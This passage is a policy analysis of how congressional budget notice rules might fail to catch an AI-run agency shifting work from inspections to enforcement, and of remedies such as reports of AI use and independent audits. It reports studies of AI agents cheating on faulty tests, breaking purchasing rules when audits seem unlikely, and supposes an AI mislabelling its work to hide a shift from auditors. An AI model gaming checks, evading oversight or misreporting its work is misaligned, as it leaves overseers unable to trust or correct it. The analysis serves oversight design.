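Congress set these limits for agencies that spend most of their money on staff. The smaller hypothetical agency described earlier paid $160,000 per employee and bought the work of 60 employees from an AI service for $1.6 million. At those prices, $1.2 million of AI does the work of 45 employees. Moving 45 employees from inspections to enforcement would have shifted $7.2 million in pay and benefits and crossed the $5 million limit.

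Whether a shift crosses the threshold also depends on when in the fiscal year it starts. With the $40 million bill and metered charges, enforcement gains $1 million a month. If the shift starts in October, the gain passes $5 million in early March, so an agency that owes 30 days' notice would have to write to the committees around the end of January. But the AI divides its work from day to day, and the agency may not know in January whether the shift will last until March. A shift that started in May would add only $5 million by the end of September, which does not exceed the Homeland Security limit.

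A metered bill also builds up gradually, since each request may cost only a few cents. Small moves that add up are an old problem. GAO's *Budget Issues*, which reviewed how the Federal Air Marshal Service moved money in fiscal 2003, recommended that Homeland Security decide how to monitor small moves that could together require notice. The department then told its components to develop a way to do so. An AI-run agency could easily keep a running total for each program, if someone decided that the threshold applied to the total.

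### The same shift with a baseline of offices

Suppose that the committees' table lists the agency's offices instead of its programs. The result then depends on which office pays for the AI:

| Offices in the baseline | Who pays the $40 million bill | Money that crosses a line |
|---|---|---|
| Separate offices for inspections, licensing and enforcement | Each office, for its own use | $12 million |
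| Separate offices for inspections, licensing and enforcement | Each office, by a fixed formula | None |
| Regional offices that each do all three kinds of work | Each region, for its own use | None, if each region's total use stays the same |
| The three offices and a technology office | The technology office | None |

An agency served by a single AI system might reasonably charge the bill to a technology office. In that case, 30 percent of the AI's work could change purpose without changing any office's budget. By contrast, GAO counted OPM's reorganization as a reprogramming even though the employees kept doing the same jobs. Adding object classes to the baseline, as OPM did, would not reveal the AI's shift, because the bill would stay in the same class.

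OPM's separate duty to consult the committees about significant reorganizations applied even if no money moved. One reason given in the explanatory statement was that such changes could affect "funding needs in future years". A committee could argue that moving 60 percent of the AI's inspection work reorganizes an activity. The agency could reply that its offices, their duties and their funding needs have not changed. GAO's decision does not settle the point, because OPM had closed one office and created another.

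### The transition and the years after it

An agency would probably have to send several notices while becoming AI-run, because it would be cutting staff, closing or merging offices, and paying a company to do work that federal employees had done. Notice rules list all of these changes, although most of the rules apply only if the agency also reprograms money. Federal Budget IQ's summary of the fiscal 2026 Commerce-Justice-Science bill also lists a requirement to give 45 days' notice of any reduction in force, the formal procedure for federal layoffs.

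Most of these triggers stop working once the change is complete:

| Trigger | During the transition | After the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cuts of 5 or 10 percent | Likely | Few employees remain to cut |
| Contracting out federal employees' work | Likely, if a company supplies the AI | The agency has already contracted it out |
| Moving or reorganizing offices | Likely | The AI can switch tasks without moving |
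| Using savings from staff cuts | Likely | The new baseline already includes the savings |
| Moving money between programs | Likely | Only if AI charges follow use |
| Ending a program | Possible | Possible, but only if money moves |

The remaining triggers can also be out of proportion to the change. If the agency had 40 employees left, laying off two would reach the 5 percent threshold in the Commerce-Justice-Science act, while moving most of the AI's inspection work might not reach any threshold.

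Even the transition could avoid some of the rules if it were slow. If an agency's staff fell by 9 percent a year through retirements, and the notice rule used a new baseline each year, the agency would never reach a 10 percent threshold. After ten years it would have only 39 percent of its original staff. An agency that ran the AI on its own servers could also argue that it had not contracted anything out.

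The transition is therefore the committees' best chance to ask how the AI will divide its work and how the agency will charge for it. After that, an agency could operate for years without doing anything on the list.

### Does the purpose of the appropriation stop the shift?

An agency may reprogram a lump sum only if its obligations "remain consistent with the terms" of the appropriation and with other laws, according to GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2020). Reprogrammed money also keeps its original conditions, as Riccard and Fiorentino point out. If the invented agency's AI used the money to collect taxes, that spending would be outside the appropriation, whatever the accounts showed.

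These limits constrain the agency much less within the lump sum. Congress has approved spending on inspections, licensing and enforcement, and the law does not generally require the agency to keep the balance among them that it described in its justification.

Congress could set aside an amount for inspections in the act itself, as it did in fiscal 2017 when it set aside $90 million for the Social Security Administration's hearings backlog. But a set-aside only fixes an amount of money, so under the fixed formula the invented agency could charge $160 million to inspections while its AI did 60 percent less inspection work. An auditor who compared the charges with the AI's use could object that $12 million of that money had paid for enforcement, but the accounts alone would give the auditor no reason to make that comparison.

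### Would the public or Congress notice?

A large shift in work should change what the agency produces. If the AI carried out inspections by itself, for example by examining photographs and safety records, the number of inspections might fall by more than half. Anyone could see the drop in the next justification, and companies, workers and reporters might notice it sooner. This visible change in output is probably the most reliable safeguard in the example, because it does not depend on how the agency keeps its accounts.

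It works less well when the AI does only part of each inspection. The AI might choose the workplaces and read their records beforehand, while people made the visits. The number of visits could then stay the same even though inspectors arrived knowing much less about where to look. The AI could also keep the count up by doing quicker checks.

People harmed by a change may complain, but complaints can take a long time to have an effect. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove it wrong. According to the paper, the system kept ministers from seeing the harm until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission, and a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. Those recipients at least had a letter demanding money, whereas workers at a factory that the AI decided not to inspect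 would not know they had lost anything.

The committees can also ask about inspections at their annual hearings, where the head of the agency would have to answer a direct question. But it is hard to know what to ask when every line of the operating plan matches the table.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could help with this kind of problem. Members of Congress have little time, their staffs are small, and agencies mostly control the records Congress relies on. Caputo proposes an AI system that committee staff could question in plain language about the records behind a new regulation, such as the assumptions behind a cost estimate or the alternatives the agency considered. The system could also alert members to patterns in an agency's activity.

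He also sees an advantage in concentrating work in a few AI systems. Correcting one of thousands of human decision-makers may have little effect on the others, but correcting an AI system changes every case it handles. By the same reasoning, Congress could find it easier to restore inspections in an AI-run agency, where one new instruction might be enough, than in one where it had to change the habits of hundreds of managers.

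Caputo's proposal suits regulations well because agencies must already compile a record to support each one. An agency's AI could change how it divides its time without such a record, so the committees' AI system might have nothing to read. Caputo also accepts that no tool can help legislators who do not want to oversee an agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is more pessimistic, warning that oversight bodies could remain in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and that their reviews might depend on still more AI.

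### Are AI logs better than timesheets?

The strongest reason to expect an AI-run agency to be more open is that software can record its own work. The FBI's agents reported their time once a day, from memory. An AI system could log every request as it happened, along with the program it served and the computing it used. In the worked example, such a log would show the share for inspections falling from 50 to 20 percent within days, even under the fixed formula.

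*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) suggests that studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could guarantee legitimacy more completely than human agencies can. An AI's recorded reasoning might show why an office dropped a line of work, which a human official may not remember or may not admit.

But a log has some of the same weaknesses as a timesheet. Someone has to choose the categories and decide how to divide work that serves two programs. If the AI that does the work also labels it, one mistake could affect the whole record. The notice rules described earlier also do not require agencies to send such logs to Congress, so Congress might never see even a perfect log.

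Better records can also help someone who wants to get around the rules. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) uses a formal model in which one government designs the oversight of AI-assisted administration and its successor inherits that oversight and may undermine it, openly or covertly. The main result is that reforms making administration easier to understand can also make it easier to manipulate after power changes hands. New leaders who knew exactly which measurements triggered an alert to the committees could change anything else without alerting them.

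### The loss of insiders

People inside agencies have exposed much that budget records missed. Weather Service employees refused to recode expenses and wrote anonymous letters, and a former contractor leaked the intelligence budget. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* notes that insiders also exposed larger scandals, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. It predicts that government AI systems will not disclose such things unless somebody designs them to, because agencies will build them to protect secrets.

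O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, adds that employees have their own duty to obey the law and have more to fear from prosecution than the President does. An AI system does not worry about prison or its reputation. O'Keefe also notes that one bad employee can do only limited harm, whereas a single AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

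Insiders are an imperfect safeguard, as the slow response to the Weather Service complaints showed. They would be a weaker one in an AI-run agency under a fixed formula, because no manager would lose money and the remaining staff would have less reason to look into a change.

An AI system could in principle do some of the complaining. The Lawfare article asks whether agencies could design AI to alert Congress in appropriate cases or send committees updates in real time. But unless Congress had already defined the appropriate cases, the agency would define them, whereas many of the Weather Service's complainants acted against their superiors' wishes.

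Logs could therefore replace much of what timesheets recorded. Employees who decide that something is wrong and tell an outsider seem harder to replace, and losing them seems to outweigh the gain from better records unless the committees receive those records.

### Drift and deliberate avoidance

An AI-run agency could drift from its plan without anyone intending it. If managers told the AI to recover as much money in fines as possible, it might move a little work from inspections to enforcement every week because enforcement brought in more money. No official would have decided to cut inspections, and the agency would not have broken a notice rule. A careful plan to avoid telling Congress could produce the same shift, and the accounts might look identical in both cases.

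| What happens | Did anyone intend it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drifts toward enforcement while a fixed formula keeps every charge the same | No | Yes |
| Metered charges pass the limit before anyone checks | No | No, without notice |
| Officials choose a fixed formula to keep such changes out of the accounts | Yes | Probably, if the formula is reasonable |
| Officials recode AI charges to keep a program under the limit | Yes | No |

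People have made mistakes and avoided the rules in similar ways. The Secret Service's late notice in 2009 appears to have been a mistake, since GAO found that officials had wrongly decided the department's guidance did not apply. The Weather Service's finance office deliberately reduced the amount of one move of funds to just under the limit.

An AI makes that second kind of behavior easier to carry out and harder to judge. With metered charges, an AI told to keep every program within its notification limit could move just under $5 million, or almost a quarter of its inspection work, without any notice, even though the instruction would look like good budgeting. It could do the same the next year if the new baseline started from the changed amounts.

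An investigator would need to see the AI's instructions to tell drift from deliberate avoidance of the threshold. Those instructions could come from above the agency. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and left the rest to the bureaucracy, where career staff could delay or quietly resist an order. An AI trained on a president's statements could apply the president's preferences to every decision, including which workplaces to inspect.

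Rozenshtein sees friction within the bureaucracy as a possible safeguard against tyranny, but he also expects AI to bring faster service and less bias. Supporters of strong presidential control would answer that the staff who resist an elected president are themselves unelected. Both sides could still want Congress to know what the agency had stopped doing.

### Do AI agents keep to rules?

If charges are metered, the agency depends on its AI to record use honestly and to stop or warn someone before a program exceeds its limit. Recent experiments give reasons for caution, although none tested a federal budget rule.

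In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct answer would fail. Their instructions were not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 percent of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

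Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected almost all of them but left them in the shared record, 34 percent of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

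Something similar could happen in an agency's accounts if one AI agent charged enforcement work to inspections because inspections had money left. The accounting system would accept the entry, as the Weather Service's did, and other agents could copy it. But Vaid studied only programming problems, each with a test that honest work could not pass, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Ordinary bookkeeping puts less pressure on an agent. In Vaid's largest networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

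*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes a test closer to government spending. Twelve models had to recommend suppliers for a company, under a rule that purchases over $1,000 had to come from vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across versions of the test.

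Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Ten of the 12 models always complied when the rule was a plain command and nothing else was at stake. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent. The models also broke the rule more often when a manager authorized it or asked them to save money. An agency's AI could face the same conflict if its instructions included both a notification limit and a goal that the limit made harder to reach.

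These results give some support to the argument for logs. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the models mentioned the rule in the reasons they gave, so a reader could have found most of them. The comparison with a real agency is loose, because the researchers deliberately made following the rule expensive and the models recommended a single purchase instead of managing a budget for a year.

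A perfectly obedient AI would not solve the larger problem, because under the fixed formula the agency breaks no rule. O'Keefe, who has argued for building government AI systems that follow the law, acknowledges that his own proposal has this limit, because laws always have gaps that a law-following AI can still use.

### Who answers for the AI's spending decisions?

The Antideficiency Act applies to people. Under the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance*, "an officer or employee" may not make or authorize spending beyond the amount available, and an AI system is neither an officer nor an employee. The penalties also assume a person. The U.S. Code's *Adverse personnel actions* lists suspension without pay and removal from office, and while an agency can switch off an AI system, it can't withhold pay from one.

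Someone would probably still be responsible. In the worked example, an official would have signed the order for the AI service, and others would have approved the charging method and given the AI its authority. OMB's *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025) defines the responsible person as someone whose action or inaction led directly to the violation. A budget officer who ignored a running total as it approached the limit could fit that description.

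The definition is harder to apply when many people each contributed a little. OMB also expects a direct connection between what the responsible person did and the agency's steps to prevent another violation. If the AI exceeded the limit because of a vendor's update, a vague instruction and a missing alert, the agency might struggle to name one person. The vendor's staff would not count, because they are not federal officers or employees.

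*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) supports keeping the responsibility with people. It treats AI, like rules and procedures, as part of a bureaucracy's infrastructure, which cannot hold responsibility. But it also notes that civil servants may defer to an AI's output much as they do to a rule. An official could truthfully say that the system had shown money was available.

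That defense would matter most in a criminal case, where the government must prove that the person broke the law knowingly and willfully. The Weather Service's finance staff had written down why they were recoding expenses. An official who told an AI only to "balance the programs" might not know that the AI had passed a limit. The agency would still have to report the violation and could discipline the official.

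The executive branch and GAO may also disagree about whether a missed notice violates the Antideficiency Act. GAO treated the Secret Service's missed notice as a violation. But according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009), the Justice Department holds that breaking a ban on using an appropriation for a particular purpose violates the act only if Congress enacted the ban as part of that appropriation. Most notice rules are in the annual appropriations acts, but the State Department's permanent rule is not, so a missed notice there might not be a violation under that view.

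OMB's guidance adds that GAO's decisions do not bind the executive branch and that agencies should not ask GAO for decisions on appropriations. The Commerce Department's inspector general did ask GAO about its reorganization. An agency unsure whether a change in its AI's work counted as a reprogramming would now take the question to its own lawyers and OMB, and the committees might never learn of it.

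Under the fixed formula, the agency would have spent only money available to it, so nobody would have to answer under the Antideficiency Act for the inspection work the AI stopped doing.

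## Which changes to the records would reveal such a shift, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is a report of AI running time by program, because it measures the AI's work. In the hypothetical agency whose AI moved from inspections to enforcement, the report would show the shift however the agency divided its AI bill. Most of the other remedies track money, so they would miss the shift if the agency charged programs for AI by a fixed formula.

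| Remedy | Closest precedent | Would it reveal the shift under a fixed formula? | Who does most of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI running time reported by program | The FBI's time records | Yes | The agency and whoever checks its logs |
| Metered charges for shared AI | GSA's USAi platform | It would replace the formula | The agency's budget office |
| A finer baseline | The Defense Department's DD 1414 | No, if it lists only dollars | The agency and committee staff |
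| Running totals of small moves | The Defense Department's DD 1416 | No | The agency's finance office |
| Tables written into law | The fiscal 2020 defense act | No | Congress |
| A duty to consult when no money moves | OPM's 2020 reorganization | Yes, if officials notice the shift and consider it major | Agency leaders and committee staff |

### Reporting AI running time

Congress already asks for some reports in physical units. In the fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees ordered the Defense Department to report every quarter on the munitions it had used, including the type, quantity and operation. Spending tables would be a poor record of this use, because the department may fire a missile years after buying it. An AI-run agency could similarly report the computing each program used in a quarter, alongside the planned amount.

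The FBI's time records are the best evidence of how well such a report might work. They showed a large shift that the bureau's staffing plan did not, but only in an audit published a year after the fiscal year ended. They were also only as reliable as their categories and the agents' entries.

Timekeeping also takes up agents' time. If each of the 8,901 field agents in the inspector general's count had spent five minutes a day on it, the bureau would have lost the work of about 93 agents. Software could log an AI system's work with much less staff time.

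But running time is only a rough measure of work. Suppose a new model needs half as much computing to review each inspection file. Inspections would fall from 50 to 33 percent of the agency's AI use even if the AI reviewed as many files as before. The report would therefore need to include the number of finished tasks and any change of model. Even then, it would not show whether the AI was checking each file as carefully.

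### Charging programs for what they use

USAi already passes usage costs on to agencies, and an agency could charge its own programs the same way. Existing notice rules would then cover the $12 million that moves from inspections to enforcement in the worked example, without a new report to Congress.

The main problem with metered charges is that they give a weaker warning as AI gets cheaper, because the same shift in work then moves less money. They would also make program managers' bills less predictable. They are still worth having because they show each program's cost more accurately, but they cannot replace a report of running time.

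### Finer baselines and running totals

A detailed baseline can be cheap to produce. The Department of Defense estimated that its fiscal 2026 DD 1414 cost about $226,000, although that figure would not include the time committee staff spend reading it or the work of requesting approval for later changes. The appropriations act was late, so the department sent the document to Congress five months into the fiscal year, and an AI could have changed its priorities many times by then.

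An operating plan would be more useful to the committees if it had a column for each program's planned share of AI use. Congress would also have to require notice when that share changed, because GAO's test for a reprogramming depends on money. Adding more lines would not help if every line listed only dollars. If the invented agency used a fixed formula to divide its $160 million for inspections among ten industries, the ten lines would still not show the shift.

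Running totals can reveal a large shift made through many small moves. In fiscal 2003 and 2004, the Army Corps of Engineers reprogrammed money more than 7,000 times, moving over $2.1 billion among its projects, according to a GAO report cited by Riccard and Fiorentino. The average move was about $300,000, less than the $500,000 that triggers notice at the Commerce Department. Committee staff could hardly have read 7,000 letters, but a quarterly table of these totals could have shown them which projects were gaining or losing the most.

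The format of such a report matters. GAO's *Budget Reprogramming* (1989) found that a semiannual Defense Department report did not total reprogrammings by fiscal year and mixed those Congress had approved with requests still pending. It also found that Congress did not require notice of substantial shifts among subaccounts, some of which were for purposes other than those first proposed. The committees now get quarterly spreadsheets for procurement and research. Civilian agencies could file similar spreadsheets, and software could keep the totals, but the totals would not change if the AI's work shifted under a fixed formula.

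### Amounts in law and a duty to consult

Writing a table into law prevents an agency from moving the money but doesn't ensure that it does the work. For fiscal 2025, Congress provided $453.8 million for the F/A-XX, a new Navy fighter, on a schedule that had the department awarding the main development contract in March. The department instead spent nearly all of the money on contract extensions that the Senate Appropriations Committee said had "minimal demonstrated value". For fiscal 2026, the committees responded by specifying the contract they wanted as well as the amount.

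A duty to consult congressional committees could cover changes in work that move no money. But OPM did not consult the committees, and GAO took almost two years to say that it should have. The law also let the agency decide which changes were "significant". Congress could instead set a threshold, such as any planned change of more than 10 percent in a program's share of AI use.

Congress could also ask for the AI's instructions. The fiscal 2026 explanatory statement directed the Army to give the defense committees all the directives and guidance behind a new task force against small drones, including any later changes. If an AI-run agency had to do the same, the committees might learn, before the number of inspections fell, that officials had told the AI to pursue fines. But they would not learn of gradual drift that happened without a new instruction. The agency might also have to send hundreds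 of minor edits, and companies could exploit any enforcement priorities that leaked.

### The case against more notices

More reports may mean committee staff read each one less carefully, and agencies already send Congress a lot to read. The Defense Department produces more than 60,000 pages of budget justifications a year, according to its *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025). GAO counted 1,429 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal 2020, up from 513 in fiscal 2000, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Probes Russia Link to “Havana Syndrome”*.

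Approval can also take months. In fiscal 1987, Congress reviewed 69 defense reprogramming requests, worth about 0.5 percent of the money obligated from the affected accounts. It acted on about half of them within 90 days. The Defense Department told GAO that the delays tied up money and discouraged officials from making requests.

The problem could be worse for an AI-run agency, since much of its advantage would come from changing direction quickly. If contaminated food began making people sick, food-safety officials would want their agency's AI working on the outbreak that afternoon. A 30-day wait would do far more harm than a late report. Congress could therefore require advance notice only of changes that officials expect to last, and accept quarterly reports of the rest.

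Besides notice rules, an agency's own approvals can cause delay. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress created to review how the Defense Department plans and spends its budget, found that moving money could take six weeks to two months even when the department did not need permission from Congress. Some program officials had stopped asking for larger moves because the process was so difficult and their superiors so often refused.

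The appropriations committees made a similar complaint in 2026, saying that their staff spent much of the review period waiting for details the department had left out of its requests. In fiscal 1987, the House committees saved time by handling requests by exception, and they moved faster than the Senate committees, which wrote a decision on every request.

There may be no threshold that satisfies everyone. Riccard and Fiorentino cite another GAO review from 1989, which found that modest changes in thresholds could greatly change the number of notices. GAO also found no clear consensus on how to improve the system, because members of Congress wanted different things from it.

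### What the defense budgeting commission recommended

The commission issued its final report on March 6, 2024. It argued that the thresholds had not kept up with the budget, and recommended raising each 2003 threshold in proportion to the growth in spending since then:

| Type of appropriation | Growth in spending, 2003–2023 | Threshold in 2003 (millions) | Commission's proposal (millions) | Threshold in 2026 (millions) |
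|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 68% | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Operation and maintenance | 98% | $15 | $30 | $15 |
| Procurement | 113% | $20 | $40 | $15 |
| Research and development | 142% | $10 | $25 | $15 |

Eventually, the commission wanted to replace these thresholds with a percentage of each account. For example, the department could move up to 0.5 percent of an operation and maintenance account, and would report to the defense committees each quarter. The commission based the percentages on the totals the department had historically moved in small amounts, so the total might not grow much. But the department could give all of the money to one program, which would be about $287 million in the Army's main operation and maintenance account.

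Under the proposal, the department could not use this authority to start or end a program or to cut an item of special interest to Congress. The commission suggested starting with a small pilot. The department would also have to explain its reasons in briefings, which might be more informative than the totals it reports now.

The commission also recommended reviewing all the department's budget lines over five to ten years and combining them where that made sense. Its best example was the Special Operations Command, which reduced its procurement lines from 36 to 26 and its research lines from 27 to 14 between 2010 and 2020. The command kept the same information in its justification books and worked with the committees before making the changes. Readers could therefore still see what the command planned to do, but it could move money more freely within the larger lines.

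### What Congress and the department have adopted

Congress has accepted fewer lines but not most of the higher thresholds the commission proposed. The fiscal 2024 explanatory statement (Congressional Record, March 22, 2024) raised all four thresholds to $15 million, which matched the commission's proposal only for military personnel. The statement also urged caution about relaxing financial controls while the department was still failing its audits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024).

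The department tried again in July 2025, asking for all of the commission's thresholds plus a $100 million threshold for science and technology. It also wanted to drop the 20 percent limit, which it said penalized small budget lines. The Army proposed a separate pilot for drones and related technology that would require notice only above $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research.

In January 2026 the appropriators approved all 13 of the Army's proposals to combine budget lines but rejected the pilot's higher thresholds, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They argued that moving money without enough oversight created uncertainty for programs and contractors, and they discouraged the department from making similar requests. They also asked for briefings on future plans to combine lines.

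The department has adopted some changes that did not need new spending authority. It is rewriting its financial regulation in plain language and building a website where congressional staff can look up summary budget data. A similar site for AI use could spare an agency from writing many separate notices.

The next defense bill may be stricter about transfers. The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats lists a $3 billion limit on general transfers, compared with $8 billion in the fiscal 2025 act.

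### What higher thresholds would hide

Higher reprogramming thresholds and fewer budget lines would help a responsive agency, whether people or AI ran it. Officials could fix a shortage without waiting for approval, and committee staff would have more time for the largest changes. But the same flexibility would let the agency make larger changes without telling anyone outside it.

In the worked example, raising the threshold for defense operations from $15 million to the commission's $30 million would mean that the shift requires notice only when the AI bill exceeds $100 million, instead of $50 million. If the committees combined inspections and enforcement in one budget line, the shift would never cross a threshold, even with metered charges.

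Congress could reduce this conflict by letting an agency move more money without approval while requiring it to report its AI use in more detail. The agency would keep most of its speed, and the committees would learn of changes within a quarter. But the committees would lose the chance to object beforehand, which matters most when a change is hard to reverse, such as closing an office or dismissing its last experts.

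### Who would check the logs?

An AI-run agency could distort any remedy that depends on how the agency labels its work. If the AI recorded enforcement work as inspections, the running-time report and the metered charges would both match the plan. Running totals and finer baselines would contain the same error. An amount written into law would be harder to change, but the agency could still charge the wrong work to it. A duty to consult would fail if the AI did not tell officials that its work had changed.

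Someone who does not depend on the AI's account of its work, such as the agency's inspector general or GAO, would have to check the log. An auditor could first compare the total computing in the log with the vendor's bill to see whether the log left out any work. If the agency ran the AI on its own servers, the auditor would need readings taken directly from the machines.

A vendor's bill would not show what the work was for, so the auditor would also have to read some of the work. GAO's 2008 review of advisory contracts is a good model because GAO read the contract files. Comparing published data with the agency's own records would not catch an AI that mislabeled work the same way in both.

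A small sample would be enough to catch a major shift. Suppose the invented agency's AI hid its move to enforcement by keeping the old labels. About 60 percent of the work labeled as inspections would be enforcement, so a random sample of 20 tasks of similar size would contain about 12 wrong labels. If only 1 percent of labels were wrong, the auditor would need to check about 300 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours.

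The auditor should choose the sample from a copy of the log that neither the AI nor the agency can edit. Some tasks would still be hard to classify because they served both programs. For those, the auditor could ask the company involved whether the agency had inspected it.
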